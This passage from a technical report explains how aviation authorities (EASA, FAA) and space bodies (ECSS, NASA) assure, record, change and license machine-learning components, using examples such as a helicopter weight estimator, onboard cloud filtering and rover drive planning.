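|---|---|---|
| Monitoring safe operation | The operator, as part of its safety management | Deviations from expected behaviour, when they occurred, how serious they were, and trends |
| Continuous safety assessment | The applicant | The same, including whether inputs have drifted from the original assumptions |
| Accident and incident investigation | Official safety investigators | The sequence of inputs and outputs, any breakdown in communication with the user, and unexpected behaviour |

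The recording should start automatically, no later than the AI system does, and continue for as long as the system operates. For the first two uses, it should also cover, as far as possible, the period before a deviation. A log that saved only the moment of the alarm would not show that a sensor had been drifting for the previous ten minutes.

Plans for approval already include continuous assessment. In CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, mentions a traffic-detection system that the agency might certify in early 2026, supported by continuous safety assessment once in service.

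Only investigators need crashworthy memory on board, because they may have to recover data from a wreck. The other two users normally get their data from aircraft that have landed safely. The memory must survive the impact and keep its contents for a long time without power. Investigators also need a way to locate it, tools to read it if it is damaged, and documents that explain the data format. A single recorder can serve all three uses, and EASA often prefers a dedicated recorder to one built into the AI system.

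An exact copy of the model also helps investigators. With the recorded inputs and the right version of the parameters, they can rerun the model on the ground and see every intermediate result. The weight estimator clears its memory before each estimate, so rerunning one requires only 350 recorded numbers, or 1,400 bytes in 32-bit format. A landing network that takes ten 224-by-224-pixel colour images a second needs about 90 megabytes of recorded images a minute. Engineers could compress the images, but that may remove details the network responded to, and the rerun might give a different answer.

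In some accidents, the system's inputs and outputs explain only part of what happened. If the pilot misunderstood or overrode the system, investigators may also need voice recordings or images of what the pilot did.

### Who gets the records

EASA wants those entitled to monitoring data to have "timely and complete access" to it, along with the tools to convert and analyse it. It does not specify who is entitled and leaves that to other rules.

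Official investigators have the strongest claim to access. In the European Union, Regulation 996/2010 gives them immediate access to flight recorders and free access to relevant records held by the operator, the manufacturer and EASA, which may not refuse. A supplier's wish to keep its network secret would not be a good reason to withhold it after a fatal accident.

The regulation reserves cockpit voice and image recordings for the safety investigation, so investigators must refuse most other requests for them. A court or another competent authority can allow disclosure if it decides that the benefits outweigh the harm. The regulation protects flight data less strictly, also allowing its use for airworthiness and maintenance. Video of a pilot's actions would probably get the stronger protection. It is less clear whether images from a forward-facing camera would, because they show the runway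 and not the crew.

The applicant is less able to get data than the investigators are. EASA expects the applicant to assess the system continuously, but the airline holds most of the data and may refuse to share it unless a contract or another rule requires it to. The airline may have promised its pilots confidentiality, or may not want a manufacturer to see how its crews fly. The applicant would be wise to agree on access with the airline before the system enters service, since its safety case may depend on detecting drift.

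An authority needs enough data to check that the monitoring works, and an applicant that refuses to show its records puts its approval at risk. The public has no general right to this data.

### Changing the model, the aircraft or the computer

Monitoring will sometimes show that the model needs more training. To make retraining easier, the helicopter team stores the network's parameters in a file separate from the code. After retraining, engineers replace the file without changing the code or its evidence. The computer verifies a checksum when it starts to make sure the file is intact.

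The team also limits the overall size of the parameters in any new file, and requires the code to avoid overflow for every file within that limit. This only partly answers Dmitriev and colleagues' objection that an applicant must verify all the behaviour such a file produces. A retrained network could stay within the limit and still estimate the wrong weight. A new design would also change the code. The 2025 network read 20 parameters over 16 steps, for example, so engineers couldn't have turned it into the 2026 version by swapping files.

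EASA lists what an applicant must redo when it reuses an approved model in a new installation or on a new computer. The list covers only unmodified models, so the retraining column below is inferred from which evidence depends on the model's parameters.

| Evidence | Retraining for the same function | New installation | New computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Check that they still apply | Redo where the limits change | Keep |
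| Data collection, labelling and checks | Redo for the new data | Redo | Keep |
| Choice of model and training method | Keep if unchanged | Keep | Keep |
| Training and test results | Redo | Redo | Keep |
| Conversion and tests on the aircraft's computer | Redo the tests; keep unchanged code | Redo most of it | Redo |
| Confidence, monitoring and recording | Redo | Redo | Redo |
| Final check that the verification is complete | Redo | Redo | Redo |

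EASA's example of a new installation is moving a function approved for one airport to another. A new helicopter type would be a bigger change for the weight estimator, because the same engine power lifts a different load. The company would probably need to retrain the network on new flight data.

Some changes that look minor require a lot of work. If engineers move to a newer version of their training software, EASA expects them to redo the learning and implementation evidence, although the data can stay the same. If a network that detects aircraft must also detect drones, they must redo nearly all of the work.

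Aviation rules class a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on the characteristics that matter for airworthiness, and as major otherwise. A company with suitable EASA approval can approve minor changes itself, while EASA normally approves major ones. A retrained network is hard to classify in advance because the company has to test it to learn how its behaviour has changed. For example, average accuracy could improve while accuracy at high altitude gets worse. The company and EASA could agree beforehand on the tests and limits an update must meet to count as minor.

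### Models that learn in service

Regulators are not ready to approve models that keep learning in service. EASA's first proposal would rule them out, and the FAA still treats them as a research topic.

Semantic preservation compares the aircraft's version with a fixed trained model, and a model that keeps learning in service has no such reference. Two helicopters that left the factory with identical networks could give different estimates a month later because one flew over mountains and the other over the sea. To rerun the model after an accident, investigators would need its parameters from that moment, so the system would have to record every update as well as its inputs. The applicant would also have to show that no sequence of flights could lead the model to learn dangerous behaviour, and nobody could test every sequence in advance.

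## How space agencies assure and approve AI

A spacecraft maker mainly has to satisfy its customer, often a space agency, whereas an aircraft maker needs an aviation authority's approval no matter who buys the aircraft. The spacecraft customer decides through a contract and a series of reviews whether the evidence is good enough. Public bodies license launch, re-entry and radio use, but they look mostly at the danger to other people and property, and much less at whether the mission will work.

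### The customer decides

European projects usually follow standards from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a joint effort of the European Space Agency (ESA), national agencies and industry. The ECSS standard for software product assurance (ECSS, 2025) makes the supplier responsible for showing compliance and handing over the evidence. This applies at each level of the supply chain. For example, a company that trains a cloud-detection network might supply a camera maker, which supplies the satellite maker, which supplies ESA. Each company can delegate assurance work to its own suppliers but stays responsible to its customer.

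The customer receives the evidence in stages, and for many documents the standard specifies the review at which they are due. The software product assurance plan, for example, is due at the system requirements review, long before anyone has trained a network.

These standards bind a supplier only to the extent set out in the contract. The software engineering standard from ECSS (2025) covers spacecraft, launchers and ground systems, but only "to the extent defined by the tailoring process", in which a project selects the requirements that suit it. ESA's *ECSS NextGen Status* (2024) counts more than 29,000 requirements across the whole ECSS system and describes tailoring as a heavy job for project teams.

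NASA has agency-wide software requirements, and its centres, programmes and projects can add their own (NASA, 2024). Technical authorities, who are engineers outside a project's chain of command, decide on requests to depart from the requirements.

A space agency can knowingly accept a risk to its own satellite that no aviation authority could accept on behalf of passengers, so it is easier to try a neural network in space than in an airliner. But the agency also wants the mission to launch on time, which gives it an interest in finding the evidence sufficient. Independent checks matter more here because the agency both buys the system and approves it.

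### How ECSS grades software

DO-178C leaves some doubt about whether a neural network's weights are design or data. ECSS defines software as instructions and data that a processing unit executes, and gives a neural network's configuration data as an example. A supplier therefore can't exempt the weights from software assurance by calling them data.

ECSS grades software from A to D according to the worst effect of a failure and whether a "compensating provision", or backup, exists:

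| Worst effect of a failure | No backup | Accepted backup |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of life | A | B |
| Critical, such as loss of the mission | B | C |
| Major damage to the mission | C | D |
| Minor or negligible | D | – |

The backup can be hardware, software or an operating procedure. If it is software, it takes the higher category. For example, if a network estimates the distance to a crewed space station during docking and an error could kill the crew, the network on its own would be in category A. If it has a suitable software backup, the backup is in category A and the network drops to B.

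EASA gives no such credit, because it rules out lowering the assurance level of items inside an AI/ML constituent. The two scales don't correspond letter for letter, but the European space guidance is clearly more permissive here. It lets a trained model contribute to a function whose failure could be catastrophic, provided something else can prevent the catastrophe.

The category also determines how much independent checking the software gets. Thales Alenia Space (2025), a satellite manufacturer, describes deep analysis of the code and design for category A, a more external analysis for B, and standard development and testing for C. Deep code analysis would reveal little about a neural network, for the same reason that structural coverage reveals little. ECSS also requires reviews and audits by people not directly involved in the work, and gives the software assurance manager unimpeded access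 to senior management.

### How NASA grades software

NASA assigns each piece of software a class and separately decides whether it is safety-critical. Class A is for spacecraft that carry people, Class B is for uncrewed spacecraft, and the classes continue down to F, for office computing. The class and the safety decision together determine the minimum requirements the software must meet under NPR 7150.2, NASA's software engineering rules. The current version took effect in March 2022 and, according to NASA (2022), expires on 8 March 2027.

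For safety-critical software, NPR 7150.2 requires the strictest structural coverage, which DO-178C requires only at Level A. It also limits cyclomatic complexity, a measure of the number of independent paths through a piece of code, to 15. The faulty three-unit network described earlier would pass both checks because its code has only one loop and one `if`, which give it a complexity of 3.

A companion document, NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2020), which the agency revised in 2022, sets out the matching work for assurance staff. NASA also has a separate organisation for independent verification and validation, with its own budget and management. NASA's *SWE-141* requires its involvement in three cases:

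- Category 1 projects, the highest of NASA's project categories
- Category 2 projects whose payloads are in the two classes with the least tolerance for risk
- any other project that the head of a mission directorate selects

A cheap technology demonstrator would normally escape this requirement, although it is the kind of mission most likely to try a neural network first.

None of these rules provides a method for judging a trained model. According to NASA's *R and D on Complex Autonomous Systems Assurance*, conventional software has an expensive but well-established path through DO-178C, but for AI-enabled systems "it is not clear if a path exists". NASA's researchers have been preparing recommendations for certifying authorities. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, May 2024) covers aerospace systems in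 general. Its co-authors include Pai, who derived the requirements for the "No Entry" sign detector, and Schumann, who worked on the runway sign classifier. The memorandum is a research report, so NASA projects don't have to follow it.

In a student poster from NASA's Goddard centre, *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy*, Lin and Logsdon (2026) warn against relying too much on tests of the model alone, because the results don't automatically extend to the whole autonomous system. For instance, a rover's obstacle detector may do well on stored images. On Mars, though, each output affects where the rover drives and what its camera sees next, so one mistake can lead the rover into terrain that wasn't in the stored images.

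### The European machine learning handbook

The most detailed space guidance is ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024). Its starting point is that engineers cannot use the existing ECSS requirements to verify machine learning for critical uses, because those requirements were written for deterministic control software. The handbook covers categories B to D but not A. It draws heavily on aviation, including EASA's definitions of the AI/ML constituent and the operational design domain (ODD).

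The life cycle runs from data through model development and model testing to system testing and operation. It is much like EASA's W-shaped process, but it contains advice where EASA sets objectives. The data stage can end with a "Data Readiness Review", before anyone chooses a model. Engineers should use the test set only once and keep artificially altered images out of it. They commonly reserve 10% of the samples for testing when there are fewer than 10,000, and can reserve 1% when there are more than a million. A test with no errors on 1,000 independent samples would still be consistent with a true error rate of 3 in 1,000, which may be good enough for sorting photographs but not for docking.

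The ECSS handbook treats explainability as one consideration in choosing a model. It advises engineers to try the simplest model first, favour one that people can understand, and move to a neural network only if the gain in performance justifies it. Where an application gains nothing from explanations, they may put performance first. EASA expects explanations for engineers and authorities at every AI level, so a supplier could follow the ECSS handbook closely and still explain much less than EASA expects.

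The handbook suggests testing robustness with noise, unfamiliar inputs and deliberately misleading inputs, and adding formal proofs where feasible. The noise should reflect how the sensor will age, because a camera in its tenth year in orbit may produce grainier images than it did in ground tests.

One piece of advice needs care. As a rule of thumb, ECSS suggests treating an F1 score above 0.9 as very good and discarding models below 0.8, though it says that the acceptable level depends heavily on the application. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are real, with recall, the share of real cases that the model finds:

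F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Consider two hazard detectors for a lunar lander:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Out of 100 dangerous boulders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 100% | 82% | 0.90 | Misses 18, no false alarms |
| Detector 2 | 82% | 100% | 0.90 | Misses none, about 22 false alarms |

Both have the same "very good" score, but one would eventually land on a boulder. A customer should ask for the two error rates separately and compare each with the safety analysis.

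#### Guidance, not requirements

The handbook contains only recommendations. ECSS tells projects to apply the existing software standards as far as possible and to leave out activities that make no sense for a trained model. It also acknowledges that each project currently defines its own standards for AI. Parts of the handbook bind a supplier if the customer writes them into the contract. Otherwise, the supplier has no general duty to describe its training data.

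This may change. ECSS (2025) lists a full standard on engineering, verifying and validating machine learning software, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, in its chart of current and planned documents. The standard was still in production or planned in October 2025. ESA has also funded a project to develop verification methods on three uses (spotting anomalies in telemetry, navigating by camera and observing the Earth), partly to help extend the handbook. At its software assurance conference, ESA (2025) listed product assurance for AI among the topics it needs to prepare for.

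Aviation's experience suggests that the wait could be long. The handbook's authors expected the aviation standard, ARP6983/ED-324, in 2023.

### Putting the model in a cage

For the more critical functions, ECSS relies on a "safety cage", which is conventional software or hardware that blocks dangerous outputs before they reach the rest of the spacecraft. This closely resembles run-time assurance in aviation.

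ECSS gives the example of a planned mission to approach another object in orbit, where a collision would be catastrophic. A network estimates the distance to the object from camera images. A Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts motion and corrects the prediction with measurements, calculates the range in which the distance should lie. If that range is 48 to 52 metres and the network's estimate is 61, the software raises an alarm. The spacecraft then relies on its other sensors or moves away.

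The filter needs at least one source of measurements that is independent of the network, such as a laser rangefinder. If it used only the network's earlier estimates, an error that grows by a few centimetres at a time could shift the expected range with it and never trigger the alarm.

In another example, a network estimates a lunar lander's height to time the firing of its engine, which wastes fuel if it happens too early and destroys the lander if it happens too late. ECSS suggests running a less precise conventional algorithm alongside the network and giving the algorithm's output more weight as the lander nears the surface.

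ECSS also advises suppliers not to "mitigate ML with more ML". The runway sign classifier goes against that advice by using a second network to check the first. For category B, the handbook suggests hardware in which the network and the cage share as little power, memory and data wiring as possible.

The handbook predicts that better methods will eventually let engineers remove the cage and rely on formal proofs. But it also says that such proofs are difficult for all but trivial networks, so the prediction looks optimistic for any network that interprets images.

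### What is different in space

#### Little real data

An airline can record thousands of approaches before it switches on a neural network for landing, but the first spacecraft with a new camera has no images from orbit until after launch. Suppliers therefore train and test mostly on simulated images, laboratory recordings or data from an older satellite. ECSS observes that the resulting bias is hard to quantify, and the system may not be tested in real conditions until the mission.

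#### Radiation

A charged particle can flip a single bit in memory, and the effect on a neural network depends on which bit it hits. If a weight of 0.5 is stored in 32-bit floating point, flipping the last bit changes it to about 0.50000006, which hardly matters. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would dwarf every other number in the calculation.

ECSS suggests deliberately flipping bits during testing to measure the damage. Suppliers can also run several copies and take a majority vote. Voting protects against radiation but not against mistakes that all the copies share. The helicopter weight estimator runs a checksum at start-up, but a spacecraft that runs for years without restarting would need to repeat the check during operation.

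#### Limited telemetry

Engineers may not get the images they need to explain a network's mistake, because the link to the spacecraft can be too slow. At 100 kilobits a second, one minute of the landing network's images would take two hours to send. ECSS recommends choosing a few indicators to send in advance of the mission, such as a summary of the inputs, the number of invalid outputs and how close the outputs came to the limits of the cage. If engineers choose poorly, they may never find out what went wrong, because nobody can retrieve a recorder from a crashed spacecraft.

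#### Delayed oversight

EASA's Level 2 assumes that a person can override the system. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, and roughly 6 to 44 minutes to travel to Mars and back. The Perseverance rover's descent to Mars in 2021 took about seven minutes, but its signal took about eleven to reach Earth, so the rover was already on the ground when controllers saw the descent begin. When the delay is too long for an override, people have to exercise oversight beforehand by setting the limits and choosing the fallback.

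#### No repairs, but safe rehearsals

Engineers cannot bring most spacecraft back for inspection, so ECSS advises keeping the original model and earlier stable versions for investigations, and building in a secure way to upload new parameters. It prefers retraining on the ground to learning on board. A new version can first run in "shadow" mode, in which the spacecraft calculates the new version's outputs but keeps acting on the old version's. This gives the supplier realistic test data at almost no risk, which partly makes up for the shortage of such data before launch.

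### Two uses that have flown

ESA launched its Φ-sat-1 experiment in September 2020 on a satellite about the size of a shoebox. Its neural network, CloudScout, filtered out images with more than 70% cloud so that the satellite wouldn't send them to Earth. The network had no control over the satellite, so the worst likely result was a lost image, which would probably be classed as minor under ECSS standards.

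The new camera had not yet taken any images in space, so the designers, Giuffrida and colleagues, adapted images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 to resemble its output. They reported 92% accuracy on the test set, with 1% false positives (clear images wrongly marked as cloudy). Most of the network's mistakes were therefore cloudy images that it kept, which waste transmission time but lose no data. The team later confirmed that the network worked in orbit.

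Operators can't normally see which images an onboard cloud filter wrongly rejects, because rejected images aren't sent to the ground. To check the filter, they have to download a random sample of the rejected images. If all 300 images in a sample are cloudy, the operator can be 95% confident that no more than about 1 in 100 of the filter's rejections are wrong.

NASA gave AI a more consequential task in December 2025, but kept it on Earth. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Claude, an Anthropic model that can interpret images, to plan two drives for the Perseverance rover. Claude chose waypoints from orbital pictures and data on the slope of the terrain, a job human planners normally do. Before transmitting the resulting commands, the engineers ran them through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December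 and 246 metres two days later.

Two successes provide almost no evidence of the planner's reliability, since at 95% confidence they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%. The case for letting the rover drive rested on the simulation and the engineers' checks, which would have been the same for a route drawn by a person. This works when engineers have hours to review a plan, which they would not have during a landing.

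### Launch and re-entry licences

A US company needs a licence from the FAA to launch a rocket or bring a spacecraft back. The licensing rules, known as Part 450, protect the public, not the mission. The expected number of public casualties must not exceed 1 in 10,000 per launch or re-entry, and the risk to any one person must not exceed 1 in a million. The rules therefore cover a neural network that steers a rocket near a city, but not one that ruins a satellite in orbit.

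Section 450.141 covers computing systems. The applicant must identify all software and data that could endanger the public by working, failing or doing something unintended, and grade each item by how much control it has over the hazard and how severe the hazard is. The applicant must also write safety requirements for each item, verify them, and give the FAA evidence of the results and the development process. An independent team must test safety-critical items.

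The section doesn't mention AI, but it is easier to apply to a neural network than DO-178C is, because the applicant traces safety requirements to test evidence without going through low-level requirements and code. For example, the applicant can trace the requirement "end the flight if the rocket will cross this line" directly to test results. The hard part is showing that the requirements are complete and that the tests cover enough situations.

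The reliability requirements are also less demanding. Where a failure could cause the most harm on the ground, the system that ends an errant flight needs a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. About 3,000 independent trials without a failure would support that figure, compared with 3 billion for a catastrophic failure condition on an airliner. An applicant could plausibly run 3,000 realistic simulations, though the FAA would have to accept that the simulator is accurate enough. In August 2025 an executive order directed the Department of Transportation to revise Part 450, so applicants need to check the current text.

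Congress has largely barred the FAA until 2028 from regulating the safety of people on board commercial spacecraft. Instead, the operator must tell them in writing what the known hazards are and that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. If a company knew that the neural network it used for landing was unreliable in dust, it would presumably have to disclose this. Airlines have no such duty, because their passengers rely on the aircraft's certification.

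In Europe, national governments issue the licences. The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025, with common rules on collision avoidance, debris, cybersecurity and environmental impact. It has no chapter on AI. An operator would have to show that its satellites can avoid collisions, but the proposal requires no special evidence if a trained model plans the manoeuvres. The AI Act's list of product laws includes none for spacecraft, though a satellite system might still fall under the Act, for example as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure.

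### Where nobody has to be told

A company that builds and operates its own satellites has no outside customer, so it may never have to show anyone how it trained an onboard neural network unless an insurer or investor asks. The FAA reviews a payload before launch but does not license what the satellite does in orbit. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses the radio link, asks how the company will limit debris and avoid collisions, but has no standard questions about training data or error rates.

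Undisclosed use of AI in a satellite matters most to the owners of nearby satellites. Suppose two companies use neural networks to plan avoidance manoeuvres, and their satellites are on course to collide. If both networks choose to climb, the satellites may still meet. Aircraft with collision avoidance systems coordinate by radio so that one climbs and the other descends, and authorities approve the equipment on both. Satellite operators can exchange their plans voluntarily, but neither company has to tell the other that a neural network is making the decision, or how it behaved in tests.
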